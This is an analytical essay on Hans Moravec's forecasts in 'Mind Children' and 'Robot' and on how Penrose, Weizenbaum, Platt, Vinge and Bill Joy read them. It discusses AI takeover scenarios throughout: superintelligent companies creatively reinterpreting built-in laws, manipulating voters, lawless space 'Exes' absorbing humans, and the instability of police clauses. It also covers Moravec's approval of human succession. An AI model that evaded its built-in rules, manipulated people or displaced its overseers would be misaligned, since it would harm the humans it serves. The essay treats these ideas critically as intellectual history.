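A robot company would have powerful modules for making plans and much simpler ones for judging which outcomes were desirable. Moravec wants the law to dictate the contents of the simpler modules. They would contain an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, perhaps the entire body of corporate law with human rights included. He wants to remove the companies' wish to cheat, because humans could hardly expect to catch cheats so much cleverer than themselves. Companies built this way would be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

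The companies would still have to interpret the laws. Moravec concedes that they may find "creative interpretations" and that people will need some time to tune the wording. But people can correct only the misreadings they notice, and a cleverer company will be better at finding ones they miss.

In February 1999 the philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted the printed book's version of this safeguard (pp. 139-140) in an email discussion. Moravec wants robots to be "securely nice in the first place" and calls every nuance of their motivation "a design choice". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who later became known for warning about it, replied in *Re: FAQ Additions* (1999) that Moravec had probably never considered that goals could arise in a machine without anyone designing them. He added that Moravec probably wouldn't have taken any precautions.

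That guess was unfair. In 1993 Moravec had listed "unintended interactions", accident and human malice as ways a company might go wrong, and had proposed a precaution against all three. Yudkowsky also admitted that his earlier impression of Moravec came from a 1986 book review, in which Moravec asked why vastly superior machines should exist only to keep "our ponderous, antique bodies and dim-witted minds" in luxury. Someone who knew only that line could not have guessed that Moravec would later design a system for doing this.

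As a precaution, Moravec proposed writing police clauses into every company's core laws, which would require companies to act together against outlaws, first by refusing to trade with them and if necessary by force. This would deal with a single company that had acquired bad goals, because the others would be just as intelligent and would outnumber it, but not with a fault that they all shared. Since every company would carry the same core laws, the companies enforcing them would have any mistake in those laws that the outlaw had.

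Antitrust rules would limit collusion between companies and make any that grew too large split into competitors. These rules support the police clauses, which fail if one company can defeat all the others. But the two are in some tension, because companies could use the means of coordinating against an outlaw to collude. According to the interview collected by Elon University, Moravec agreed in 1995 that these arrangements were unstable, and said that everything would depend on how people created them.

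Only humans would vote. They would set the tax laws, and the main political task of the century would be to protect their retirement benefits. If robots could vote, they could abolish the taxes. In the article, Moravec calls the vote "one of the very few advantages humans retain". In the book, he puts it more strongly, and the passage that Bostrom quoted describes keeping the vote from robots as a "matter of life and death to humans".

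Moravec describes how this could fail. To sell things to people who already have everything, companies would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and manipulate their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". He is writing about shopping, but the customers are also voters, and a company that could steer them toward a new product could presumably steer them toward a tax cut. Perhaps the built-in laws would forbid this, but the security of the vote would then depend on the security of the software.

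There is also a moral objection. Moravec says there should be few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because enslaving a human takes force, whereas a designer can make a robot that enjoys the role. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) records that the philosopher Peter Asaro criticised him in 2001 for arguing that we should keep the robots "enslaved" and for saying so little about what we might owe them. The paper also found his treatment of machine ethics in *Mind Children* thin.

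Anyone who accepts Moravec's reasons for welcoming the machines will find the objection hard to dismiss. Parents who designed a child to enjoy servitude, then justified the servitude by the child's enjoyment, would persuade few people.

The remaining danger comes from humans who replace their own bodies and brains with robotic parts. Companies' built-in laws would limit the powers they could sell to people, but these humans would have a company's abilities without its laws. Moravec thinks a ban would drive such conversions underground and lead to "very ugly confrontations", while complete freedom would let transformed humans trample the planet. As a compromise, he proposes letting people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human, including the pension, the vote, police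 protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive enough money to set up a home in space, and complete freedom there.

Moravec adds that voters might allow one copy of the person to stay behind, "psychologically modified to prefer staying". This concession is odd given his view that a person is a pattern, since the copy that stays has had its pattern altered to suit the law.

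Exile removes dangerous people from Earth but doesn't make them less dangerous. Moravec expects the space frontier to develop faster than "Earth's tame economy" because it has more competition and fewer rules. He suggests extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but the defenders would be companies that pay heavy taxes and obey the law. Their potential attackers would do neither, so the defence would fall further behind with each year of peace.

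### The Exes

Moravec calls the inhabitants of this frontier Exes. Some are ex-humans who accepted exile, and others are ex-companies, the space divisions of firms that have failed on Earth. Ex-humans have no built-in laws. Ex-companies do, but the laws rarely apply so far from people and taxes. They also lose their force as the companies rewrite themselves "without direction from human voters".

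The arrangements that protect people on Earth would help to produce these beings. Moravec expects high taxes on large and dangerous plants to push companies' research into space. Competition, which the antitrust rules are meant to preserve, would bankrupt some of the parent companies, and each bankruptcy could leave a superintelligent division in space that answers to nobody. He describes both steps plainly and does not treat them as a flaw in the plan.

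Exes would trade inventions, skills and whole personalities. They would specialise as animals do, and parasites would evolve among them. Moravec compares this world to pond water under a microscope, though its creatures might be the size of planets. An Ex that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", he writes, and another Ex will take its materials, energy and useful thoughts and reorganise them for its own purposes. This "may be routine" for humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" before leaving. A few might escape beyond the solar system, like newly hatched turtles scrambling to the sea under swooping birds. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption, like students meeting company recruiters, "or Faust soliciting bids for his soul".

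The prediction concerns humans who convert themselves and leave late, not those who stay at home with their pensions, so quoting it as Moravec's forecast for humanity in general would drop a condition. Even with that condition, it is grim. Moravec had offered uploading in *Mind Children* as a way to avoid being outclassed, but here the people who take it up too slowly become raw material for those who took it up sooner. The word "may" softens this only a little, because "routine" follows two words later.

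Moravec also gives reasons to expect Exes to behave decently. They would live for a very long time and could remember their dealings with billions of others, so a reputation for honesty would be valuable and cheats would find few partners. Ex-humans would probably remain "humanly decent", since nobody would choose to become a psychopath. To stay stable while redesigning themselves, Exes might keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles. In the interview collected by Elon University, he also argues that they would have a practical reason to keep the peace, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces".

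These reasons apply best to equals who expect to deal with each other again. A newcomer from Earth has little to trade and no friends to avenge her, so an established Ex might lose no reputation or energy by eating her. Moravec also makes natural selection "the final arbiter" of which constitutions spread, so decency survives only where it helps a constitution spread.

Bill Joy quoted the book's best-known dark passage, about the marsupials of South America, in 2000 and made it famous. Reviewers had already noticed other dark passages. Killheffer (1999), who reviewed *Robot* for a science fiction magazine, reports that Moravec expects the machines to let us live out our lives on a peaceful Earth. But their interests may eventually become "incompatible with old earth's continued existence", and they would then preserve us "in some form". Walker quotes a description of that form, in which simulated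 humans carry on living on a simulated Earth without noticing the change, as "valued houseguests of transcendent patrons".

Part of Moravec's case for this hospitality is that the simulations would occupy only "a tiny fraction" of the machines' capacity. Walker was unconvinced. She wrote that she might be a distant mind child of the amoeba but felt no urge to replay the contents of its mind, and that a computer empties its trash at a click. She is right that the small demand on capacity shows only that the machines could easily keep us, since they would also need some reason to want to.

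### "Bow out when we can no longer contribute"

The sentences by Moravec that alarmed readers find easiest to quote come from his own synopsis of the book, where he writes that robots "will displace humans from essential roles" and then, "Rather quickly, they could displace us from existence." He treats the loss of our jobs as certain but the loss of our lives as only possible, and his remark that he is "not as alarmed as many" applies only to "the latter possibility". A quotation that begins at "Rather quickly" leaves out the contrast between "will" and "could".

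Moravec says he is "not as alarmed as many", which leaves room for some alarm, but he expresses none. His reason is that the machines are our progeny and "humanity's best hope for a long-term future". He then writes that it "behooves us" to give them every advantage and "to bow out when we can ...". With "behooves", he is telling people what they ought to do, whereas the text before it could be read as a forecast of bad news he had accepted.

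It is less clear what Moravec means by advising us to bow out when we can no longer contribute. He could mean retiring, since performers who bow out leave the stage and go on living. His timetable supports this reading if contributing means doing useful work, because we can no longer do that after about 2050, when the pension begins. But he has just been writing about displacement from existence, and his next paragraph opens by saying that "we can probably arrange for a comfortable retirement before we fade away", as though retirement were a qualification to his advice. This suggests that bowing out means ceasing to exist. He probably means both, as elderly parents hand over the family business and die some years later, and he sees no need to separate the two. Nothing in the synopsis suggests that anyone should hasten the death.

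The same sentences are very probably in the printed book, so a critic who quotes them is quoting Moravec's considered text and not just his publicity. Killheffer quotes the sentences about displacement and alarm as what Moravec "writes" in *Robot*. He could have taken them from the synopsis, but he also quotes phrases about the old Earth that do not occur there, so he was evidently quoting from the book itself. Dewdney, who describes chapters of the same Oxford edition in detail, quotes the sentence about bowing out with one comma fewer than the synopsis has.

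Both reviewers also show that a short quotation can be fair. Killheffer cut the second sentence before Moravec's reason, but he marked the cut and gave the reason in his own words. In 1988 the Kirkus reviewer had promised that the robots wouldn't take over, but Kirkus Reviews (1998) reported a graceful retirement "before the machines replace us entirely" and added that Moravec was content with this.

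Moravec is more confident about one of his distant predictions than about some nearer ones. He predicts that the coming century will bring intelligent machines, "barring cataclysms", and the end of human work. The comfortable retirement is a weaker claim, because it depends on people voting for it and on what the synopsis calls "advance planning and diligent maintenance". He admits that his forecasting tools are "totally inadequate" for the period after 2100, and he presents as speculation both the colonising wave of robots and the "Mind Fire" that burns across the universe. His one unhedged claim about that period is that the future belongs to the "wild" intelligences beyond our control.

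Moravec also makes separate recommendations for the "tame" machines and the wild ones. He wants people to build tame superintelligences that will protect and support them "for a while", and the taxes, the built-in laws and the ban on robot voting all serve that purpose. None of these safeguards is meant to prevent succession, so describing them as his plan for keeping humans in charge would mislead readers as badly as leaving them out.

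Giving the machines "every advantage" must refer mainly to the wild ones, since the tame ones live in disenfranchised bondage. This weakens Moravec's argument that the machines are our children. He called them family because they would grow up among us, learn our skills and share our values, but that describes the tame machines, which stay on Earth and serve. Our heirs are the wild machines, the Exes, which leave Earth, rewrite themselves and let the laws we gave them lapse.

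## Readers who were alarmed before Joy

When Bill Joy quoted *Robot* in 2000, Moravec had been worrying reviewers for eleven years. Several objected to uploading, which they thought would destroy the person it was meant to save. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected to a view of human beings that made their replacement look harmless. Few reviewers were mainly afraid that machines would wipe out the human race, though Charles Platt did ask Moravec about the end of humanity in an interview for *Wired*, and Moravec answered cheerfully. Most of these readers wrote that Moravec approved of what he predicted, and they often attacked him for it.

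### Minds without bodies

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, used the word "horrific" twice in *Matter Over Mind* (1990), his essay on *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. Both times he was describing Moravec's story of the robot surgeon, not extinction.

Penrose thought the patient would die without noticing. She feels no difference when she presses the button, but Penrose replied that many parts of the brain work so subtly that a volunteer might not notice if a small part stopped working. He argued that as the surgeon removed more of her brain, less of her would remain to notice anything, and her awareness would fade regardless of what the computer did. Her reports would therefore be least reliable at the end of the operation, when they mattered most. Moravec has a partial answer, since the surgeon also checks the program's signals against those of the living tissue,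 but Penrose did not accept that a program with the right signals would have to be conscious.

Penrose set out three possibilities, and how much he feared the rest of Moravec's forecast depended on which was true. If thinking is computation and consciousness comes with it, as Moravec assumed, people would eventually have to face a future like the one in the book, though perhaps not within forty years. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer might imitate everything a brain does without being conscious. If Searle was right, the machines would still overtake us, and people who gave up their authority and their bodies would leave the planet to robots that felt nothing, a prospect Penrose called "dismal". Penrose himself believed that conscious thought depends on physical processes no computer can imitate, so that computers would never understand anything and humans would stay in charge.

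Searle's suggestion that the machines might have no conscious experience most undermines Moravec's reasons for approving of them. Moravec welcomed them as children, and nobody can be glad that a child is flourishing if it experiences nothing. Penrose complained that Moravec did not even discuss this possibility.

Penrose also worried about control when he discussed computer viruses. Moravec had imagined viruses mutating and evolving by themselves, and wrote that "the fun has just begun". Penrose found Moravec's calm "alarming". He argued that natural selection had operated among living things for thousands of millions of years, and he could hardly conceive of trusting a new version of it inside computers. The objection applies with more force to *Robot*, where Moravec leaves natural selection to determine which principles survive among the Exes.

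Penrose's main complaint was that readers could not tell Moravec's science from his speculation. One example was the simulator that would run time backwards and resurrect the dead. Penrose called this a total misconception, because nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough and faster computers would not help. If he is right, the simulator could not provide one of the consolations Moravec offered, the resurrection of people who die before anyone can scan them.

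Penrose mostly reported Moravec's views fairly. He told readers that Moravec found uploading attractive, and he presented his own horror as a personal reaction that others might not share. He quoted the description of the operation at length and marked most of his omissions, but not the one that removes the patient's moment of darkness and the point where she opens her eyes. More seriously, he reduced Moravec's reason for approving of the machines to joining the computers because we cannot beat them, and he omitted the argument that they would inherit our culture.

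Other people soon misreported what Penrose had called "horrific". In January 1990 the moderator of an online nanotechnology group, summarising Penrose's essay, applied the word to a future in which everyone uploads into unconscious machines. Penrose had called that future "dismal". Five years later Platt wrote that Penrose had applied "horrific" to "some of Moravec's concepts", when he had applied it to only one.

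The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles reacted to the same operation in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She writes that her book began with a roboticist's dream that struck her as a nightmare, and she asks how someone as intelligent as Moravec could believe that a mind can be separated from its body. She traces the belief to the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, when researchers began to treat information as something that stays the same whatever carries it. Hayles argues that information always needs a material carrier, and that human thought depends on the kind of body it takes place in.

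Moravec gives his patient a new body in a style and colour of the patient's choice. Hayles objects that he treats bodies as things a person could swap. She describes the surgeon as puréeing the brain in a kind of "cranial liposuction". Moravec's surgeon does remove the discarded cells by suction, but her summary leaves out the button, and with it the patient's agreement to each step. Her concern is disembodied minds, not extinction. She even argues that becoming posthuman need not mean the end of humanity, only of one conception of what a human being is.

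### What Weizenbaum meant by *Mein Kampf*

According to Platt, Weizenbaum complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum was an MIT professor famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. He was born to Jewish parents in Germany in 1923 and left for the United States in 1936.

By early 1990, Weizenbaum had compared Moravec's book with *Mein Kampf* for its consistency and its contempt for human beings. *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("Artificial intelligence as the final solution to the human question"; Weizenbaum, 1990) prints a lecture he gave about the book in Klagenfurt, Austria, on 1 February that year, along with an interview from the next day. When the interviewer, Uschi Loigge, reminded him of the comparison, he let it stand and explained it. In the 1920s, he said, people had thought Hitler's book and his small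 party too trivial to worry about. Moravec's ideas seemed equally absurd, and people might again conclude that they need not think about them.

Weizenbaum was afraid of the idea that a person is only a pattern and a process, and the rest jelly, not of the robots. If people came to believe this and expected to disappear anyway, he said, a nuclear war might not seem so bad. He had read about 25 reviews of *Mind Children*, and complained that they all asked whether Moravec's plans would work and missed this danger. He himself believed that uploading was impossible in principle, and gave the example of someone who mentions a hand on his shoulder. A listener whom the police have arrested will understand this differently from one who remembers a lover, but both need a shoulder and a life in which people have touched it.

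Weizenbaum also had evidence that Moravec was not alone. About twenty years earlier, he had attended a seminar with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Someone asked where the participants' loyalty would lie in a conflict between human beings and intelligence in the universe. Weizenbaum recalled that he was the only person there who voted for humanity. This is his own memory of an argument he lost, but it is more direct evidence of whether other researchers would accept being replaced than any quotation from Moravec.

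He was an uneven reporter of Moravec's views, and got his first name wrong, calling him Heinz. He read long passages aloud in his own German translation and paused over the claim that little need be lost. He said this could mean that humans are not worth much, but that Moravec meant the machines would pass on everything of value, which is a more generous explanation than most critics have given. Yet his translation says that very little *will* be lost, which makes Moravec sound surer than he was.

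The lecture becomes unfair when Weizenbaum says that his colleagues "demand" the disappearance of humanity. Moravec expected it, welcomed it and wanted to help evolution along, but he did not propose to kill anyone. Weizenbaum told his Austrian audience that he was using "final solution" in its original sense, the extermination of Europe's Jews.

Eight years later an interviewer asked Weizenbaum to justify the analogy. In the English version of that conversation, *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* (Pörksen, 2023), he grants that Moravec does not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror. But he says the two share the degradation of the human and the fantasy of a perfect new man who must be created "at all costs". The Nazis had called Jews vermin, which helped to make murder seem legitimate, and calling people machines might also make their end seem bearable.

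The two metaphors differ greatly, because the Nazis used theirs to say that certain people deserved to die, while Moravec described people as patterns to say what about them was worth saving. "At all costs" is also a poor description of him, since by 1993 he was proposing to pay everyone a pension first. Weizenbaum had made this kind of comparison before, in a review for The New York Review of Books that likened the rhetoric of two other writers on AI to a speech by Goebbels. But part of Weizenbaum's argument survives these objections, since a book can make an outcome easier to accept whatever its author intends, and Moravec wanted his readers to accept this one.

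### "I don't consider it a demise"

Platt, a science fiction writer, could raise his objections with Moravec in person. In their interview, *Superhumanism* (Platt 1995), Moravec conceded that his safeguards were unstable. The questions leading up to that concession help clarify what he conceded.

Platt asked whether robot companies would look for loopholes in their built-in laws, as human companies do. Moravec pointed to his police clauses. Platt objected that these were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He added that crafting the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

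He was describing a job for the best minds of the twenty-first century, but quoting only the three words would make him sound as if he were giving up.

Even if those minds succeeded, the laws would not bind the machines that bankrupt companies had left in space. Moravec expected these machines to use up the materials and sunlight around them, spread towards Earth and eventually want the planet too. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt. He added that the takeover would be "swift and painless", because the machines would be so far beyond us that we would not realise what had happened.

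The words "under these conditions" matter because he was describing what happens once wild machines surround the Earth. But he did not think that condition was remote, and he put the probability of his projection at 50 percent or more. Quoting that figure would convey his confidence better than quoting any of his adjectives.

When Platt said that the machines would bring about our demise, Moravec replied, "But I don't consider it a demise." He said the robots would continue us, and would no more make us extinct than children do their parents. The comparison is weaker here than in *Mind Children*, where the aged parents silently fade away, because children do not usually end their parents' lives, even painlessly, when they need the house.

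His second reason was that the robots were much more likely than our biological children to resurrect us. He thought they would be curious about their origins and would simulate us so many times that we were probably living in a simulation already. Platt concluded that, by this reasoning, the human race was almost certainly extinct. This argument for staying calm depends on recovering the past, an idea Penrose had called a misconception five years earlier.

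Moravec also argued from natural dangers. The Earth might suffer another ice age, an incurable disease or a large comet strike, and the sun might become unstable. "Sooner or later," he said, something would come along that humans could not survive in their present form. This is a good reason for some of our descendants to leave the planet or become hardier, but not to hurry, because a comet that may be a million years away does not justify a takeover in the next century or two. The argument also assumes that the survivors count as us, which is the point in dispute.

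His last reason was more a matter of taste. He asked whether we really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera." He thought people had already played out most of the interesting possibilities of human relationships, and that far better stories would follow.

Platt asked about people who did not want any of this. "They'll get used to it!" Moravec said, beginning to sound impatient. He then said that nobody would impose the machines on anyone, because people would choose to buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learned, then one that seemed to understand them. Yet a moment earlier he had said that progress is "inflicted" on people as evolution is, and had compared himself to a mosquito pushing at a rolling boulder. Both statements could be true, since customers could choose each robot freely without anyone choosing the overall result. But then their choices would not show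 that humanity had consented to succession, because households that never bought a robot would lose the Earth too.

Platt's deepest doubt was about Moravec's motive. He wondered which had come first, Moravec's wish to become more than human or his proof that this would be a good idea. Moravec joked that his endorphin levels might have been misadjusted early in life. Platt suspected that he was a very intelligent man who found the everyday world boring. Weizenbaum had offered a more hostile explanation in Klagenfurt, that men who build artificial minds envy women's ability to bear children. None of these guesses bears on whether the machines would be a continuation of humanity, but Platt's is a reason to check Moravec's reasoning, as Platt had done for most of the interview.

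Platt does best of these readers on the five questions. He keeps Moravec's conditions, gives Moravec's safeguards and reasons at length, and states his own doubts in the first person. A later extract shows how easily this balance is lost. Elon University, which keeps a database of old predictions about the internet, reproduces the exchange about our demise. In the biographical note below it, the university says that Moravec predicted the "extinction of humans", although he denies in the quotation that the word applies. The description is biologically defensible, but the note leaves out the disagreement.

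### Extinction and the missing name

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. He cites Moravec's *Mind Children* twice, both times about hardware and not as evidence of an extinction risk. The book is his source for the steady growth of computer power and for an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had agreed with that estimate.

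Vinge does not mention Moravec when he discusses the danger. He calls the physical extinction of the human race one possibility, and adds a remark from Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. He does not tell readers that Moravec welcomed the machines, but he had no need to, since he was citing him on computer speeds. Vinge was not hostile to Moravec either. Platt quotes Vinge as saying that Moravec "puts the rest of the technological optimists to shame", and that he meant this as praise.

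Vinge nevertheless gave a strong argument against safeguards like Moravec's. He wrote that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than a machine without them, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous one. Moravec could reply with his police clauses for machines on Earth, but he had no such reply for space, where he agreed that the unrestricted machines would win.

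The philosopher John Leslie came closer to what Joy would do. *The end of the world* (Leslie, 1996) surveyed possible causes of human extinction, from diseases to high-energy physics experiments. The abstract of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999), published a year before Joy's essay, adds to a similar list of threats "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable". Moravec fits that description, but the abstract doesn't name anyone.

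Times Higher Education's *The end is nigh* also reports views without naming the people who hold them. It says that several people in AI suggest it might be good if computers replaced all of us, since they could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter, and that at least one expert has announced that he is working towards this. It then raises the same doubt as Penrose, that even very clever computers might not be conscious and so might not have lives worth living. Without the expert's name, readers cannot check what he said or whether he attached any conditions to it.

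By 1999 newspapers were discussing the question in connection with Moravec. The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* discussed his book *Robot* alongside new books by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT, all published within a few months of one another.

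## Bill Joy's use of Robot in 2000

Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed that people give up developing some technologies altogether, and he drew part of his evidence from Moravec's *Robot*. His essay appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, which had printed Platt's interview five years earlier. Joy presents Moravec's forecast at length and keeps its main condition, but he never mentions that Moravec welcomes what he predicts and thinks of the machines as humanity's children.

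### From Kurzweil to Kaczynski to Moravec

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dates his unease to autumn 1998, when Ray Kurzweil joined him and the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from a panel that Joy had missed. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear someone he respected treat them as a near prospect. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

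One passage in Kurzweil's book troubled Joy more than the rest. Its author supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. If people let the machines make the decisions, they will become so dependent that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people keep control, it will belong to a tiny elite with no use for everyone else. The elite may kill the rest, let them die out, or keep them fed and entertained like domestic animals. The reader learns only on the next page that the author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning".

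Joy began handing Kaczynski's passage to friends and watching them discover who had written it. At around the same time he found *Robot*, which gave him more to try out on them, "material surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". The essay therefore uses Moravec as a second source for the argument, with better credentials than Kaczynski. Joy introduces Moravec as a leader in robotics research and a founder of the world's largest robotics research programme.

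Moravec supports Kaczynski up to a point. Both expect machines to take over all useful work, and both consider a future in which people live on what the machines produce. Kaczynski wrote that nobody can guess how machines left to themselves would behave, though Moravec had speculated about it at length. Kaczynski feared dependence and a ruling elite, whereas the paragraphs Joy chose from Moravec describe competition for resources. They disagree most about whether a comfortable life without work is desirable. Kaczynski thought that people who no longer had to strive for anything would need treatment to make them content. According to The Futurist, Moravec also compared retired humanity to pets or to animals in a nature preserve, but he still recommended retirement.

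Robots are one of three dangers in the essay, alongside engineered organisms and molecular machines. Joy's main worry is that all three could copy themselves, so that a single accident or malicious person could do enormous harm. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and protected information, but these technologies might require only knowledge, and companies are developing them for profit. Joy rejects escaping into space, because our problems may follow us there, and building defensive shields, because he thinks the shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they kept out. He instead proposes relinquishment, which means holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model is the American decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions. He wants verification that would extend to private companies, and a code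 of conduct for scientists resembling the Hippocratic oath. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, reports that Joy meant the essay to recall Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb.

### The marsupials of South America

Joy quotes three paragraphs of *Robot* under Moravec's heading, "The Short Run (Early 2000s)". In the first, Moravec writes that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors" and gives South America as an example. The continent was once separate from North America, and its mammals were marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. Then the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two continents. Within a few thousand years, placental mammals from the north, with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems, had eliminated almost all the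 southern marsupials.

Moravec then applies the rule to people. "In a completely free marketplace", he writes, superior robots would do to humans what the northern mammals did to the marsupials. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and their bidding would raise prices until people could no longer afford what they needed to live and "biological humans would be squeezed out of existence". In this account, robots need not wish anyone harm, because the industries raise prices "incidentally" while trying to beat each other.

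In the third paragraph he adds that there is "probably some breathing room", because real markets are not completely free. Governments collect taxes and could use them to support people "in high style on the fruits of robot labor, perhaps for a long while".

Joy deserves credit for quoting that paragraph. If he had only wanted to frighten people, he could have stopped at "squeezed out of existence", and the cut would have been hard to notice. Instead he gives readers, in Moravec's own words, the condition on which the forecast depends and Moravec's reason for thinking that the condition does not quite hold.

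In *Technological Growth and Unemployment*, the sociologist Riccardo Campa (2014) also reads Moravec's 1993 version of the short run conditionally, as a picture of what might happen if governments did not try to guide events. Campa distinguishes four possible futures, the planned or unplanned end of work and the planned or unplanned end of robots, and uses Moravec to illustrate the unplanned end of work. In this scheme, Joy's relinquishment would be a planned end of robots. But Moravec's taxes and pensions amount to a planned end of work, so he describes both the planned and unplanned versions and recommends only the planned one. Joy's extract contains the beginnings of both versions.

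Joy very probably copied the words accurately. The marsupials do not appear in the 1993 article, where the section with the same heading begins with the industrial revolution, so Moravec must have added them later. Where Joy's shorter quotations overlap with the article, they differ from it only in ways that are consistent with Moravec revising his sentences for the book. In 1993, for instance, Moravec wrote of a human "transformed into an extensible robot", and Joy has "transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot". Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, copied passages from the printed book for a mailing list, and they differ from the article in similar ways. In the article, Faust solicits bids for his soul, and the book adds that he solicits them "from competing devils".

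The extract's context affects its meaning more than any of these details. It comes from chapter 5, where, according to his synopsis, Moravec suggests how to keep tame machines looking after us. In the article that became the chapter, the section follows an account of robots clever enough to act on an instruction like "earn a living", and leads into the argument about lost jobs, taxes and the universal pension. Moravec evidently put the marsupials before that argument to show why people would need the pension. Joy quoted the marsupial passage and the opening words about the proposed remedy.

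The heading is also misleading, though Joy copied it accurately. In April 2000, "The Short Run (Early 2000s)" above a passage about extinction suggested that robots might starve us within a few years. Moravec meant the early decades of the century, and Campa takes the phrase to cover its whole first half. In the article it is the first of three headings. Under "The Short Run", machines take people's jobs and governments work out how to share the proceeds. "The Medium Run (around 2050)" covers the comfortable retirement. The Exes, the lawless former humans and former companies that might wipe us out, appear only in "The Long Run (2100 and beyond)", which Fehlinger places on page 143 of the book. A reader who saw only the first heading would place the threat of extinction about a century too early.

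Joy does not test the marsupial argument, which leaves out property ownership. Unlike the marsupials, humans own the land and minerals that the robot industries would want, so if those industries bid up the price of land, its owners would get richer. Moravec had noticed this in 1993, when he wrote that under present law "owners remain unless they sell out". A free market could squeeze out everybody only if people lost their property as well as their jobs.

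By the time he wrote *Robot*, Moravec expected competition to end dividends, but a landowner can charge rent to whichever company wins. The argument is much stronger for people who own nothing and live on their wages. There are a great many of them, so the danger is serious even without the comparison to marsupials, but it looks more like mass destitution than extinction.

Moravec had also changed his account of prices. In 1993 he expected essential goods to become extremely cheap, and people to go without because they had no wages. In the book, the industries outbid people for the world's matter and energy, which they want for their own purposes. The second account is more frightening because a government could easily give away cheap goods, but to feed people in the second case it would have to take resources from industries that had a use for them.

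### "Nice" robots and dangerous humans

After the extract Joy writes, "A textbook dystopia - and Moravec is just getting wound up." Joy is entitled to his own verdict in the first half, but the second half suggests that Moravec is growing agitated as he contemplates something dreadful. The verdict is also an odd description of the paragraph before it, in which people live in high style at the robots' expense. One might call that a dystopia for Kaczynski's reason, that people whom others keep in comfort are not free, but Joy doesn't say whether he accepts that reason.

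Joy then reports that, according to Moravec, our main job in this century will be "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries". In the 1993 version, the main job of voters is "protecting their retirement benefits", and the industries' cooperation matters because it pays for those benefits. Joy leaves the benefits out, which makes the job sound like appeasing a hostile power.

According to Joy, people are to do this job by passing laws "decreeing that they be 'nice'". He reports that a safeguard exists but makes it look sillier than it is. A reader who knew nothing else would imagine a parliament simply ordering superintelligent machines to behave, whereas Moravec wanted the laws built into the machines' motives, so that they would be, in the phrase Bostrom quoted, "securely nice in the first place". Joy also attaches a note to the word "nice" setting out Isaac Asimov's three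 fictional laws of robotics. Moravec did start from Asimov, but he had in mind something closer to the whole of corporate law.

Joy makes a much better objection later in the same essay, though he doesn't connect it to Moravec. After a career spent trying to make software reliable, he writes that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". This applies directly to Moravec's claim that every nuance of a robot's motivation is a design choice, and Joy's experience made him unusually well placed to say so.

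Joy treats Eric Drexler's safeguards more fairly than Moravec's. He tells readers that Drexler proposed a shield of tiny machines to protect living things against dangerous replicators. He says some of Drexler's proposals now seem naive to him, because the shield might itself attack the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. The same objection could be made to Moravec's planetary defence, in which superintelligent companies would combine to fight off threats from space, since anything strong enough to defeat the Exes could also defeat us. Joy does write that "similar difficulties" apply to shields against robots, but he never tells readers that Moravec had proposed one.

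Joy's remaining quotation from these pages gives Moravec's view that a person would be a serious threat "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot". Joy puts it in the same sentence as the laws about niceness, which makes it easy to miss that Moravec is contrasting the two. The companies would have built-in laws and the transformed person would not, which is probably what "unbounded" refers to.

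Joy leaves out Moravec's answer, which was to exile such people to space. The omission does Moravec little harm, since an exile can come back. But Joy also leaves out the point on which the two men are closest. Moravec wanted to keep some abilities out of everybody's hands on Earth, and he wanted the companies' built-in laws to include clauses "limiting the powers they can sell to people". This is a kind of relinquishment, although Moravec would let the forbidden work continue off Earth and Joy wanted it stopped everywhere.

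Joy fears that the new technologies will give terrible power to individuals, and remarks that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. The transformed human is also the extreme case of this fear, because a Kaczynski who could turn himself into a superintelligence would be more dangerous than one who was a molecular biologist.

### Whether "extinction" is a fair word

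Joy summarizes Moravec as saying that the robots "will eventually succeed us - that humans clearly face extinction". The first part is exactly right, and "eventually" partly corrects the impression that the heading gave. Joy treats the second part as a restatement of the first, but Moravec thought it was a different claim, and a false one, as he had told Platt in 1995.

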